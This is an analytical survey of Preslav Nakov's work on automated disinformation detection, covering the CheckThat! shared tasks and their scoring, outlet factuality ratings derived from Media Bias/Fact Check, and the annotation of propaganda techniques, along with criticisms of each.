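# Preslav Nakov's influence on automated disinformation research, and the criticisms of it

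## Who Preslav Nakov is and how the influence spread

Preslav Nakov is a Bulgarian computer scientist best known for his research on detecting disinformation automatically. He works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He took a master's degree at Sofia University and, in 2007, a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. After a research fellowship in Singapore, he joined the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha in 2012. His early papers dealt with word meaning and with mining biomedical texts. He turned to disinformation at QCRI, and the project list on *User:Preslav*, his profile on the Association for Computational Linguistics wiki, shows roughly when. A project with MIT on Arabic speech and language ran from 2013 to 2016, its successor had "fact verification" in the title, and in 2018 Nakov became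 principal investigator of Tanbih. Tanbih, also a collaboration with MIT, aims to limit the effect of fake news, propaganda and media bias by making people aware of what they are reading, and it includes a public news aggregator. In 2022 Nakov moved to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, where he chairs the NLP department, according to the speaker's biography *Prof Preslav Nakov*.

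Three tasks recur in Nakov's disinformation work. Rating outlets for factuality means giving a whole newspaper or website a single grade, such as low, mixed or high, for how accurately it reports. Propaganda detection means marking where a text uses rhetorical devices such as loaded language or appeals to fear. Claim checking starts with picking out the statements worth checking and ends with deciding from evidence whether they are true.

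### How a shared task steers research

Much of Nakov's influence spread through shared tasks, public competitions in which all teams get the same data, submit predictions for a hidden test set and are ranked on one measure. Before applying the format to disinformation, he co-chaired SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks on the meaning of language, from 2014 to 2016. In 2018 he co-founded CheckThat!, a yearly set of fact-checking tasks at the European evaluation conference CLEF.

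The calendar on CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF 2026* (2025) gives the usual sequence. Registration opens in November. In December the organisers release training data, which consists of texts and their gold labels (the answers treated as correct when training or scoring a system). Teams build their systems over the winter and spring. In May the organisers release the test texts without labels, and the teams send back their predictions, or "runs", within days. The organisers score the runs and rank the teams. Each team writes a paper on its system, other researchers review the papers over the summer, and everyone meets at the conference in September.

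The choice of measure matters more than it may seem. Suppose six of ten outlets have the gold label high, three mixed and one low. A majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common label, rates all ten high and gets six right. A second system also gets six right, but not the same six. It rates three of the high outlets correctly and the other three low, two of the mixed outlets correctly and the third high, and the low outlet correctly.

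Macro-F1 can separate the two, though accuracy cannot. For each class, precision is the share of the system's answers for that class that are right, recall is the share of the class that the system found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For the class "high", the baseline has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.75. Its F1 is zero for the other two classes, so its macro-F1 is 0.25. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average number of steps on the scale by which the answers miss, so lower is better. The baseline misses three outlets by one step and one outlet by two, a total of five steps over ten outlets, so its MAE is 0.5.

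| System | Correct | F1 high | F1 mixed | F1 low | Macro-F1 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "high" | 6 of 10 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Rival system | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.7 |

The rival wins by a wide margin on macro-F1 but loses on MAE to a baseline that ignores its input, because rating a reliable outlet "low" counts as an error of two steps. So whoever picks the measure influences who wins, and probably also what people build the following year.

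The organisers also set the question, and teams adapt when it changes. In 2025, teams in the CheckThat! task on numerical claims only had to give a verdict. For 2026, the organisers also asked them to rank a language model's written chains of reasoning, and scored the ranking. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, trained their system to score chains of reasoning. They tuned one of their two approaches on the average of macro-F1 and the organisers' ranking measure, and took design ideas from earlier CheckThat! teams' papers. However, the lab's website lists Vinay Setty and Venktesh V, not Nakov, as the task's organisers.

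Nakov's own task in 2026, organised with Tanmoy Chakraborty of IIT Delhi, was new. It asked for a full fact-checking article, given a claim, its verdict and a set of source documents. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a study by the organisers, whose first author was Dhruv Sahnan of MBZUAI. The organisers planned to base the main ranking on an average of automatic scores for how well the article agrees with the one a professional wrote, whether the cited sources support the sentences that cite them, and what share of the supplied sources the article cites.

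Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, began by analysing the scoring program, and wrote that "the scorer's mechanics, not fact-checking in general, determine our design choices". Their entry came second with 0.484, while the organisers' baseline, plain articles by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, scored 0.272. Their system uses a template to print an opening line, one sentence copied from each source with "According to" and the site's name in front, and a closing line. It uses a language model, the same small one that the scorer uses, only to check whether a copied sentence will pass. When the team had language models write the whole article instead, the score fell by 0.026 with a smaller model and by 0.070 with a larger one (on trial samples of only 29 and 50 articles).

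The third-placed team used a language model to write the prose and scored 0.428. Nearly all of its lead over the baseline came from citing a larger share of the sources, 0.902 against 0.329. Truong and Tian (2026) write in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* that this is partly because their program ends the article with a sentence listing the sources it discarded as empty or irrelevant, which then count as cited. They add that this "does not reflect genuine engagement with those sources' content".

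The organisers chose this measure because they wanted to assess usefulness to fact-checkers more than similarity to a published article, and because part of the test data was already public, which made copying a risk. They also planned a secondary ranking for writing quality, with a language model as judge. Two papers from one task aren't enough to establish how common this kind of tailoring is, and the same teams might have taken a quite different approach under another measure.

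### Counting teams and citations

CheckThat! has grown since its first edition in 2018, when 30 teams registered and 9 submitted runs (*Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification*, 2018). In 2025, 177 teams registered, 83 took part and 54 submitted papers (Alam, Struß and colleagues, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab*, 2025).

| Edition | Teams registered | Teams that took part | Share |
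|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 2019 | 47 | 14 | 30% |
| 2020 | 67 | 23 | 34% |
| 2021 | 132 | about 44 | a third |
| 2022 | 137 | about 51 | 37% |
| 2023 | 127 | 37 | 29% |
| 2024 | 130 | 46 | 35% |
| 2025 | 177 | 83 | 47% |

Teams can register without taking part, so the third column is the better measure of participation. *Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (2020) gives the counts for both 2019 and 2020, which show steady growth from a small base. Participation then roughly doubled in 2021 and stayed roughly level for the next three years, according to figures from Nakov and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the CLEF–2022 CheckThat! Lab on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic*, and Barrón-Cedeño, Alam and colleagues, in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab*. It jumped in 2025, when the lab offered tasks in more than 20 languages, and some of the increase may reflect the wider choice.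 That can't be the whole explanation, since the 2023 edition offered five tasks in seven languages and drew fewer teams than the year before.

For 2026, the team papers give the number of teams only for individual tasks, and they disagree on the number for article generation. Galat and Rizoiu report placing second of 11 teams, while Truong and Tian report placing third of 9. Galat and Rizoiu also mention an organisers' baseline and an outside sample submission. Counting those two as teams would explain the difference, but neither paper explains it.

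The totals also don't show which tasks the teams chose. In 2021, according to *Overview of the CLEF--2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (2021), 25 teams entered the task on fake news detection, 15 entered the one on finding claims worth checking, and only 5 entered the one on finding out whether someone had already checked a claim. In 2019, the organisers wanted to study whether useful web pages improve claim verification, but *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat!* reports that too few teams took part for the study to go ahead.

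Citation counts are harder to interpret. Scopus, a citation database, lists 48 citations for *The CLEF-2023 CheckThat! Lab* and 43 for *The CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab*, both by Barrón-Cedeño, Alam and colleagues. Each paper announces that year's tasks, so entrants have an obvious reason to cite it. With 37 and 46 teams taking part in those years, the counts may measure little beyond the competition itself. According to *Preslav Nakov*, his MBZUAI faculty page, a Stanford list places him among the top 2% of the world's most-cited researchers over a whole career. His career also includes machine translation, sentiment analysis and biomedical text processing, so the ranking doesn't isolate his disinformation work.

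### Students, colleagues and co-organisers

Nakov's influence also spread through his collaborators. Several of the closest are better described as colleagues than as students, since they had research groups or posts of their own. Alberto Barrón-Cedeño was second author of the 2018 overview, worked at the University of Bologna by 2020, and was first author of the lab's papers in 2023 and 2024. Giovanni Da San Martino, another author from 2018, was first author of the 2020 SemEval task on propaganda techniques. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2023) list Da San Martino at the University of Padua and Firoj Alam at QCRI, Nakov's former institute. Alam was later first author of the 2025 overview. All three kept co-organising with Nakov after he or they had moved elsewhere.

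Ramy Baly was first author of the 2018 paper that set up the rating of outlets, which he wrote with Georgi Karadzhov, Dimitar Alexandrov, MIT's James Glass and Nakov. Dilshod Azizov has continued this research at MBZUAI. He co-authored the 2023 lab paper, which included tasks on the bias and factuality of news media. Underline's page of conference presentations, *Preslav Nakov*, lists Azizov as lead author of a joint paper on detecting both across languages.

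Pepa Atanasova, who earlier published as Gencheva, left the competition, and her later work became a reference for it. She co-wrote the 2018 overview with eight others and was first author of its companion paper, *Task 1: Check-Worthiness* (2018). She later worked on explaining verdicts, with a model that picks a few sentences out of a finished fact-check as a short justification. Truong and Tian cite that work as one of the steps towards the article-writing task of 2026. They also note as a weakness that the model needs an article that exists only after somebody has checked the claim.

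### How much to credit to one person

Judging by the bylines, Nakov's part in CheckThat! seems to have shrunk relative to that of others. In 2018 he was listed first of nine authors, including Barrón-Cedeño, and in 2022 first of twenty. In 2023 he was last of thirteen, a position that in computer science often, though not reliably, goes to a senior researcher. In 2025 the names after the second were in alphabetical order, so his position isn't informative. In 2026 he was seventh of twelve, behind Julia Maria Struß of the University of Applied Sciences Potsdam. Struß (2026) also sent out the call for participation, *CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*. It seems at least as reasonable to read this change as a sign that his influence has spread as that it has faded, since a competition that depended on one founder would probably not have drawn its largest field with other people leading it.

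The contribution also includes money and staff, which bylines don't show. Some of the research behind the 2022 edition took place under Tanbih, and Tanbih's *CheckThat! Lab Shared Task at CLEF 2023* (2023) lists the project's team as a co-organiser of the 2023 edition. But other institutions also provided funding. The Qatar National Research Fund supported three of the 2021 organisers, and French and German public funders supported four of the 2026 organisers.

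Claim verification would probably have developed in much the same way without Nakov. RumourEval, a SemEval task on judging whether online rumours are true, ran in 2017, a year before CheckThat! began. Leon Derczynski was its first author, and Nakov was not among the organisers, though he had co-chaired SemEval until the year before. FEVER, a separate competition on checking claims against Wikipedia, also arose independently of him. Its three labels (supported, refuted, not enough information) have become the standard scheme, as Truong and Tian note. Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel had framed fact-checking as a prediction task even earlier.

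The argument that CheckThat! made a difference is stronger for check-worthiness, which has been one of its competition tasks since the first year, and for Arabic, which it included alongside English from the start. Even the Arabic work had several originators, including Tamer Elsayed of Qatar University.

Nakov's share of the credit is probably larger for propaganda techniques than for claim verification, where other groups had already set much of the agenda. In their list of related competitions, Struß and colleagues include three SemEval tasks on propaganda in English news articles and memes, from 2020, 2021 and 2024. Nakov co-authored all three, with Da San Martino as first author of one and Dimitar Dimitrov of the other two. Nakov belongs to the group that compiled the list, however, so it may favour work the group knew best.

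## Rating whole news outlets for factuality

Nakov's main argument for rating outlets is that checkers can do it before a story is published. Checking a single claim requires evidence, such as how reliable media report it and how readers react to it. That evidence takes time to build up, and the claim may reach millions of people in the meantime. An outlet's existing rating gives some indication of how far to trust each new story as soon as it appears. In *Can We Spot the “Fake News” Before It Was Even Written?*, Nakov (2020) accepts that this is only an "initial (imperfect) idea" of the story's reliability. He also expects outlets to have trouble evading such a system, because emotional language helps false stories spread and an outlet that toned it down to avoid detection would lose readers.

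The argument holds only if outlets that published false stories in the past keep doing so, and if a program can rate outlets nobody has rated yet. Human raters already cover thousands of outlets, and those ratings can simply be looked up. A program's practical value therefore depends on how well it rates the remaining outlets, which will often be new, small or foreign.

### The first dataset and classifier

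*Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2018) set up the task in the form that Nakov's later work kept. The team took their gold labels from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a volunteer-run website that rates news outlets for political bias and factuality. Very few of the 1,066 outlets in their dataset had MBFC's top rating, "very high", so they merged it with "high", which left 542 high, 268 mixed and 256 low. They inferred some labels, for example by counting satirical sites as low.

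For each outlet, the program collects 10 to 100 articles (94,814 in all). It computes 141 features of each article, including word choice, sentiment, readability and the number of Facebook shares, and averages them across the outlet. It adds information from the outlet's Wikipedia page and Twitter profile, the form of its web address (an ending like ".com.co" often imitates a real news site) and its rank by web traffic. It feeds all of this into a support vector machine, a standard method that learns boundaries between classes from labelled examples. The team trained the program on four fifths of the outlets and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every outlet.

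| Information used | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "high") | 50.84 | 22.47 |
| Traffic rank | 50.75 | 22.46 |
| Web address | 53.28 | 39.30 |
| Twitter profile | 54.78 | 48.23 |
| Whether a Wikipedia page exists | 59.10 | 43.53 |
| Everything from Wikipedia | 62.29 | 55.52 |
| Text of the articles | 64.35 | 58.02 |
| All of the above | 65.48 | 59.91 |

The full system is clearly more accurate than the majority-class baseline, but it still misclassifies about one outlet in three. The text of the articles contributes most to its accuracy. The Wikipedia result is more worrying, because knowing only whether an outlet has a page raises accuracy by eight points. This shortcut is sensible on average, since established outlets tend to have pages and short-lived, disreputable sites don't, but it puts careful new local papers at a disadvantage because they don't have pages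 either, and they are the kind of outlet people would need the program to rate.

Two years later, Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2020), in *What Was Written vs. Who Read It*, reached 71.52% accuracy on a revised set of 864 outlets, where always answering "high" gives 52.43%. The 2018 system, retrained on the same outlets, got 66.45%. For the new system, the researchers switched to BERT, a pretrained language model, to represent text, and added YouTube videos and data on each outlet's audience. It's unclear which addition helped most with factuality. They credit the combination of articles and Wikipedia, but the row numbers and feature counts in their results table match articles combined with audience data.

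### The 2023 competition and its baseline

In 2023 Nakov and six colleagues turned the task into a CheckThat! competition. *Overview of the CLEF-2023 CheckThat! Lab Task 4 on Factuality of Reporting* (Nakov, Alam and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 1,189 outlets with about 10,000 articles, again with three factuality levels derived from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). Teams rated each outlet from its articles, and the organisers ranked the teams by mean absolute error.

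The test set had 72 outlets rated high, 31 rated mixed and 19 rated low. A system that always answers "high" misses each mixed outlet by one step and each low outlet by two, so its MAE is (31 + 2 × 19) / 122 = 0.566. A system that picks one of the three levels at random should score about 0.915. The organisers published neither figure for the test set, but the results look different when compared with them.

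| Entry | MAE | Total steps missed |
|---|---|---|
| CUCPLUS | 0.295 | 36 |
| NLPIR-UNED | 0.344 | 42 |
| Accenture | 0.467 | 57 |
| UBCS | 0.541 | 66 |
| *Always "high"* | *0.566* | *69* |
| Awakened | 0.705 | 86 |
| *Random guessing (expected)* | *0.915* | *112* |
| Official baseline | 0.943 | 115 |

All five teams improved on the baseline by a margin, as the organisers wrote, but random guessing would probably have beaten it too. The last-placed team did worse than a system that ignores its input, and the fourth-placed team beat that system by only three steps over 122 outlets.

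The official baseline was a support vector machine that used word counts. On the development set, which had almost the same mix of outlets as the test set, its error was 0.392, well below the 0.533 from always answering "high". The same error on the test set would have placed it third in the final ranking. Instead, its error rose to 0.943, which looks more like a fault in the test run than the result of a harder test, though the organisers don't discuss it.

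The winning team, CUCPLUS, still did well. It fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with a training method meant to make it more robust, and its mean absolute error (MAE) was about half that of a baseline that gives every outlet the same rating. The weaker entries may be better than their MAE suggests, but the overview doesn't report macro-F1, which would show whether the last two teams identified some of the low-factuality outlets.

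### Whether the labels are sound

All of these scores measure agreement with MBFC, so they are only as reliable as MBFC's ratings. In 2018, Poynter called the site's method unscientific, and the Columbia Journalism Review objected that its assessments were subjective, which leaves room for personal bias and inconsistency. Neither was examining Nakov's work, but their criticisms also apply to it because MBFC supplied the labels for every dataset of his described here.

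Nakov's group addressed this problem for political bias. In 2020 Baly and colleagues dropped outlets labelled "left-center" or "right-center" because they considered those labels ill-defined, and merged the extreme labels with their neighbours to reduce the effect of potentially subjective decisions, but they did not change the factuality labels. Nakov, An and colleagues (2024) suggest a reason in *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media*, where they say that factuality, unlike bias, can be settled objectively by checking whether a piece of information is true. That works for a single claim, but to grade an outlet, somebody has to choose which stories to check, decide whether one grave error outweighs ten small ones, and draw a line between "mixed" and "high" factuality.

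The best reply to the charge that MBFC's ratings are subjective came in 2023 from Hause Lin and colleagues, who were outside Nakov's group. They compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites, including MBFC's, and found that the sets generally correlate highly. The criticism of MBFC's method may be fair, but this agreement would be hard to explain if its ratings were mostly personal whim.

However, agreement between raters doesn't show that their ratings are accurate. If a small outlet publishes many false stories that no fact-checker notices, every rater who relies on published fact-checks will rate it too high, and their ratings will still agree closely.

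Raters rely on some of the same evidence. MBFC considers how often an outlet has failed checks by established fact-checking organisations, and other raters who consult those organisations will tend to reach the same grade. The overlap is only partial, because NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, also looks at whether an outlet corrects its errors and discloses its owners. These criteria make its ratings more independent of MBFC's, but they are signs of good practice and don't measure how many of the outlet's stories are true. Correlations between ratings can't show on their own how much of the agreement comes from shared fact-checks.

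A direct test would be to check a random sample of articles from each outlet and count the errors. One earlier study did something close to this on a small scale. According to Baly and colleagues, it used 1,627 articles from nine outlets that BuzzFeed journalists had checked by hand. At the same number of articles per outlet, the 1,066 outlets in the 2018 dataset would require nearly 200,000 checked articles, which probably explains why nobody has done it. A sample of fifty outlets would give some idea of how closely MBFC's grades match the real error rate.

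### Copying an outlet's label to its articles

Once researchers have a label for an outlet, they can copy it to every article the outlet has published and get a huge training set with little extra work. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, tested what systems learn from such data. They used NELA, a collection of news articles compiled by another research group, with labels derived from MBFC. In one of their examples, an accurate Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen is labeled unreliable because the Daily Mail is.

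They trained RoBERTa to classify articles as reliable or unreliable, using equal numbers of each. Accuracy was 96.94% when they split the articles at random, so that the same outlets appeared in training and testing, but fell to 80.36% when they tested only on outlets absent from training. The lower figure is an average over five splits, with a standard deviation of 11.91 points, and accuracy on the worst split was below 60%.

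Another experiment explains most of the gap. Zhou and colleagues scrambled the labels, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer reflected an outlet's quality, and split the articles at random again. The system still reached 95.04%. It can only have done this by identifying which outlet an article came from and applying the label it had learned for that outlet.

This is a strong objection to a common practice, but it mostly doesn't apply to Nakov's outlet ratings. Baly and colleagues wrote in 2018 that copied labels are fine for training but problematic for testing, where they wanted labels for individual documents. In their experiments each outlet is a single example, so it can't be in both the training and test data. In 2020 the group trained BERT on 30,000 articles with copied labels, but took them from 298 outlets that weren't in the dataset. The 2024 survey still recommends copying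 labels for training, and mentions the noise this causes.

A second finding by Zhou and colleagues does carry over. Their system did best on new outlets that resembled outlets with the same label in the training data. It did worse on outlets with fewer than 100 articles, and most of its mistakes were on political news. A new disinformation site may well have few articles, cover politics and differ from earlier ones, so the lower end of the range between splits is a better guide to performance in practice than the average.

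### Asking a language model about an outlet

By 2025 Nakov's group was trying a different approach. The main method in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov et al., 2025), on which Nakov was last author, didn't involve collecting any articles. The researchers put 18 questions about each outlet to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, such as where it stands on gun control and whether it is credible, then trained a classifier on the combined answers. The best version matched MBFC's labels for 80.6% of outlets, compared with 57.1% for always answering "high" and 51.0% for asking GPT-3.5 to rate each outlet from its name alone.

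The improvement over 2018 is large, but the datasets differ (this one has 4,192 outlets with factuality labels), so not all of it can be attributed to the method. The team plotted the errors against each outlet's popularity and country, and found that the system does worse on less popular outlets and on those outside the United States. They give these results only as plots without numbers, so the size of the gap is unknown. They explain it by saying that the model's training data included more about famous and American outlets. They also say it is uncertain how well the method works for outlets that were not in the training data.

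The model may also have been trained on MBFC's own pages, in which case some of the 80.6% would be recall of published ratings. The paper doesn't test for this, but *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), by Loru, Nudo and colleagues working independently of Nakov, reports a result consistent with such recall. Six language models rated 2,286 news sites from the text of their homepages, and the results were compared with NewsGuard's ratings. When the models were given only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. The models therefore seem to base their ratings mostly on what they learned about an outlet in training, which will be of little help in rating a newly founded one.

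Loru and colleagues also found that the models wrongly marked down reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites NewsGuard considers unreliable. They agreed with MBFC on more than 90% of the sites it rates as high or low credibility, but much less often on those in the middle, 75% of which GPT-4o mini called unreliable.

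All of these models are now old. Newer ones probably have more information about obscure outlets, and they can search the web, so the popularity gap may have narrowed. Searching doesn't help much, though, when nobody has written about an outlet yet.

The group's most recent dataset, MBFC-2025, is larger than the early ones and has finer grades. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (May 2026), which Nakov co-authored, covers 2,550 outlets on five levels, with labels that the team collected from MBFC in 2024. The systems draw on articles, Wikipedia pages and networks that link outlets by shared audience, by hyperlinks or by similarity as judged by GPT-3.5. One system that uses only articles and Wikipedia gets 75.62% of the factuality ratings right, compared with 52.76% for always guessing the most common rating, but its macro-F1 is only 51.78%.

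Much of that difference comes from the rare levels. The dataset has 1,347 high and 970 mixed outlets, but only 147 low, 56 very low and 30 very high. A tenth of the data is held out for testing, so about three outlets determine the score for "very high", which makes up a fifth of macro-F1. Small differences in macro-F1 between systems therefore mean very little. The five levels restore a distinction that the earlier datasets had dropped, but there are hardly enough outlets at either end to test it.

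### Acting on a rating

How accurate a rating has to be depends on what people do with it. In 2020 Nakov considered readers' awareness the most important part of the fight against disinformation, and Tanbih accordingly shows a profile of each outlet next to its news. A 2022 article from MBZUAI described a more forceful use, in which Nakov's approach would flag unreliable domains to block. By contrast, *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* says its framework is intended for transparency and research, "not for content filtering or personalization". It also warns that summaries and profiles may deepen polarisation if readers rely on them instead of the full context.

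The 2025 results suggest roughly what would happen if a platform blocked every outlet that the best system of Mujahid and colleagues rated "low". MBFC agreed with 73.6% of the system's "low" ratings, so about one in four blocked outlets would be ones that MBFC rates mixed or high. The system found 65.0% of the outlets that MBFC rates low, so about a third of those would stay up. The errors would probably affect small and non-American outlets more, and these also have the fewest means to complain. The system could still give readers and fact-checkers a useful first hint. These numbers seem to support the warning in the 2026 paper, which is hard to reconcile with automatic blocking unless a person reviews each case.

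In 2024, Michael Schlichtkrull proposed an alternative to the single score: a "media background check", which is a short written account of an outlet, with details such as its owners, political leaning and record of failed fact-checks. He derived 6,709 of them from MBFC's pages and had language models write their own versions, which were much better when the models could search for information. In his evaluation, the background checks helped both people and language models judge material from the web.

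A text can describe an outlet as careful on local politics but wrong about vaccines, whereas a single score averages the two into "mixed". A text also gives readers reasons they can check and gives the outlet specific claims to dispute. But the reference texts come from the same volunteers as the scores, and MEDIAREF, a newer work on background checks (July 2026), also draws on MBFC. If MBFC has missed an outlet's false stories, a background check modelled on MBFC's page for that outlet will probably omit them too.

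## Marking propaganda techniques in text

Nakov's group at QCRI first looked for propaganda much as it rated factuality, by using labels assigned to whole outlets. In *Proppy*, Barrón-Cedeño, Da San Martino and colleagues (2019) presented a program that groups online news by event and ranks the articles on each event by how likely they are to contain propaganda. They trained it on articles from known propaganda sources, using stylistic features. *Tanbih* (2019), a paper on the group's news aggregator, reports an F1 of 82.89% for a classifier of this kind on 10,000 test articles.

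That score measures agreement with labels copied from outlets. Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier trained on such labels can score well just by recognising the source. A single score for an article also gives readers no reason to believe it.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019), on which Nakov was last author, therefore proposed a different task, in which a system has to mark the exact words where a propaganda technique appears and name the technique.

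### Eighteen techniques

The team drew its list of techniques from earlier scholars, who disagree on how many there are (one counts seven, another at least 24). The team kept only techniques that appear in journalism and that a reader can judge from the text alone. This rule excluded card stacking, the selective use of facts, because spotting it requires other sources.

| Technique | What the writer does | Instances |
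|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Uses emotionally charged words | 2,547 |
| Name calling, labeling | Attaches a label the audience hates or loves | 1,294 |
| Repetition | Repeats a message until readers accept it | 767 |
| Exaggeration, minimisation | Makes something seem bigger or smaller than it is | 571 |
| Doubt | Questions someone's credibility | 562 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Stirs up fear of the alternative | 367 |
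| Flag-waving | Plays on national or group feeling | 330 |
| Causal oversimplification | Names one cause where there are several | 233 |
| Slogans | Uses a short, striking phrase | 172 |
| Appeal to authority | Offers an authority's word as the only evidence | 169 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presents two options as the only ones | 134 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | Closes discussion with a stock phrase | 95 |
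| Whataboutism | Charges an opponent with hypocrisy instead of answering | 76 |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Ties an idea to a hated group | 66 |
| Red herring | Brings in something irrelevant | 48 |
| Bandwagon | Argues that everyone else is doing it | 17 |
| Obfuscation | Stays vague on purpose | 17 |
| Straw man | Refutes a distorted version of the opposing view | 15 |

The paper's examples include "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting" for loaded language, "Bush the Lesser" for name calling, and "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" for doubt.

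### How far the annotators agreed

The team first tried crowdsourcing, but found that ordinary annotators were unlikely to call a text propaganda when they agreed with it. They then hired professional annotators from the company A Data Pro. Two people marked each article independently, then met with a third, the consolidator, to discuss every instance and settle the gold labels. The work took 395 hours and covered 451 articles, about 350,000 words. MBFC still influenced the choice of texts, since 372 of the articles came from outlets it considers propagandistic, but it did not influence which words the annotators marked.

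The annotators agreed poorly at first. The team measured agreement with γ (gamma), which compares the position and technique label of each span and equals 1 when two annotators match perfectly. For the two pairs of annotators, γ was 0.30 and 0.34 on position alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique had to match too. The measure is strict, but the team itself called such values low.

After the discussions, the figures on position ranged from 0.42 to 0.76. These figures compare each annotator with the final labels, which that annotator had helped to decide, so they don't show that two people reading a new article would agree any better than before. However, *When Agents Persuade* (2026), which used the corpus to train detectors, presents them as a rise in agreement.

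Most of the disagreement came from one annotator overlooking something the other had marked. Of the 11,122 instances that only one annotator had spotted, the annotators kept 5,921 (53%). The finished corpus has roughly 7,500 instances, so about four in five of its gold labels seem to have started with a single reader. If careful readers miss this much, both will sometimes miss the same instance, and a system that correctly finds it will lose points. More readers per article would reduce that problem, but they wouldn't resolve the disagreement over the other 47%, which one trained annotator considered propaganda and the group rejected.

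Agreement depends heavily on the question and the text. For *When Agents Persuade*, two annotators judged whether whole articles were propaganda and reached 0.85 on κ (kappa), another agreement measure with a maximum of 1. The researchers dropped one technique, doubt, from their analysis because agreement on it was too low. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), which Nakov co-wrote, reports 0.76 on a third measure, Krippendorff's α, for short posts that mix languages. These scores aren't interchangeable with γ scores, but they suggest that agreement was low in 2019 partly because the articles were long and annotators had to mark exact boundaries, as well as because of the subject.

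### Credit for partly right answers

Since even people rarely choose identical boundaries, the team designed a measure that gives partial credit. Let S be the set of spans a system marks and T the set of gold spans. For every pair of spans with the same technique, the scorer counts the characters they share, written |s ∩ t|, and then computes:

- Precision = (1/|S|) × the sum of |s ∩ t| / |s|
- Recall = (1/|T|) × the sum of |s ∩ t| / |t|

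Here |S| and |T| are the numbers of spans, and |s| and |t| are the lengths of single spans in characters. F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose a gold span has 20 characters and a system marks 10 of them. Precision is 10/10 = 1, recall is 10/20 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. A system that marks 40 characters, including all 20 gold ones, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is also 0.67. A system that marks the right characters but names the wrong technique scores 0.

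Each span counts equally, whatever its length, so missing one loaded word lowers recall as much as missing a long passage labelled as doubt. The average span of doubt is about five times as long as the average span of loaded language.

The team's best system extended BERT by lowering the scores for every technique in a sentence that seemed free of propaganda. It reached an F1 of only 22.58% on the full task of finding spans and naming their techniques, slightly above plain BERT's 21.39%. When it only had to find the spans, it reached 38.98%.

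### SemEval-2020 Task 11

The first competitions on the corpus confirmed that the task was hard. The best score at a 2019 workshop was 24.88%. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) split the task into two subtasks. In span identification, teams had to find the propagandistic fragments without naming the technique. In technique classification, they received the correct fragments and had to name the technique in each. The organisers added 90 test articles, and at least three further experts reviewed the labels on these.

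They also cut the list from 18 techniques to 14, because the rarest ones had too few examples for systems to learn from. They merged whataboutism, straw man and red herring, since all three divert attention from the argument. They also merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, since both judge an idea by who supports it. They dropped obfuscation.

The organisers later found a scoring bug that had little effect on the ranking. In the corrected results, the team Hitachi won span identification with an F1 of 51.74%, against 0.32% for a baseline that marks random spans. ApplicaAI won technique classification with 63.74%, against 25.20% for a baseline that uses only the fragment's length. Hitachi combined several pretrained language models. ApplicaAI used its system to label new text, then retrained it on those labels and the gold ones.

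These are large improvements on 2019, but the second score would be lower in practice, because a complete system has to find the fragments itself instead of being given the correct ones. Its mistakes in finding them carry over when it names the techniques.

### Memes, languages and narratives

In *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) moved from articles to memes. They collected 950 English memes from public Facebook groups and extended the list to 22 techniques, two of which apply only to images. Annotators labelled the words of each meme first and then the whole meme. They found smears in 263 memes from the words alone and in 602 with the picture included, so a program that reads only the text will miss much of the persuasion. The best F1 scores were 0.593 for naming techniques in the text, 0.482 for also marking where they appear, and 0.581 for naming techniques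 in the whole meme.

The 2023 task used news articles again, this time in several languages. Systems had to identify which of 23 techniques each paragraph used, but not the exact spans, and new subtasks covered an article's genre and framing. The 2024 task covered memes in English, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Arabic. Its organisers arranged the techniques in a hierarchy so that systems could get partial credit for choosing a related technique. The 2019 paper had already suggested something similar, on the grounds that confusing loaded language with name calling is a smaller mistake than confusing it with reductio ad Hitlerum.

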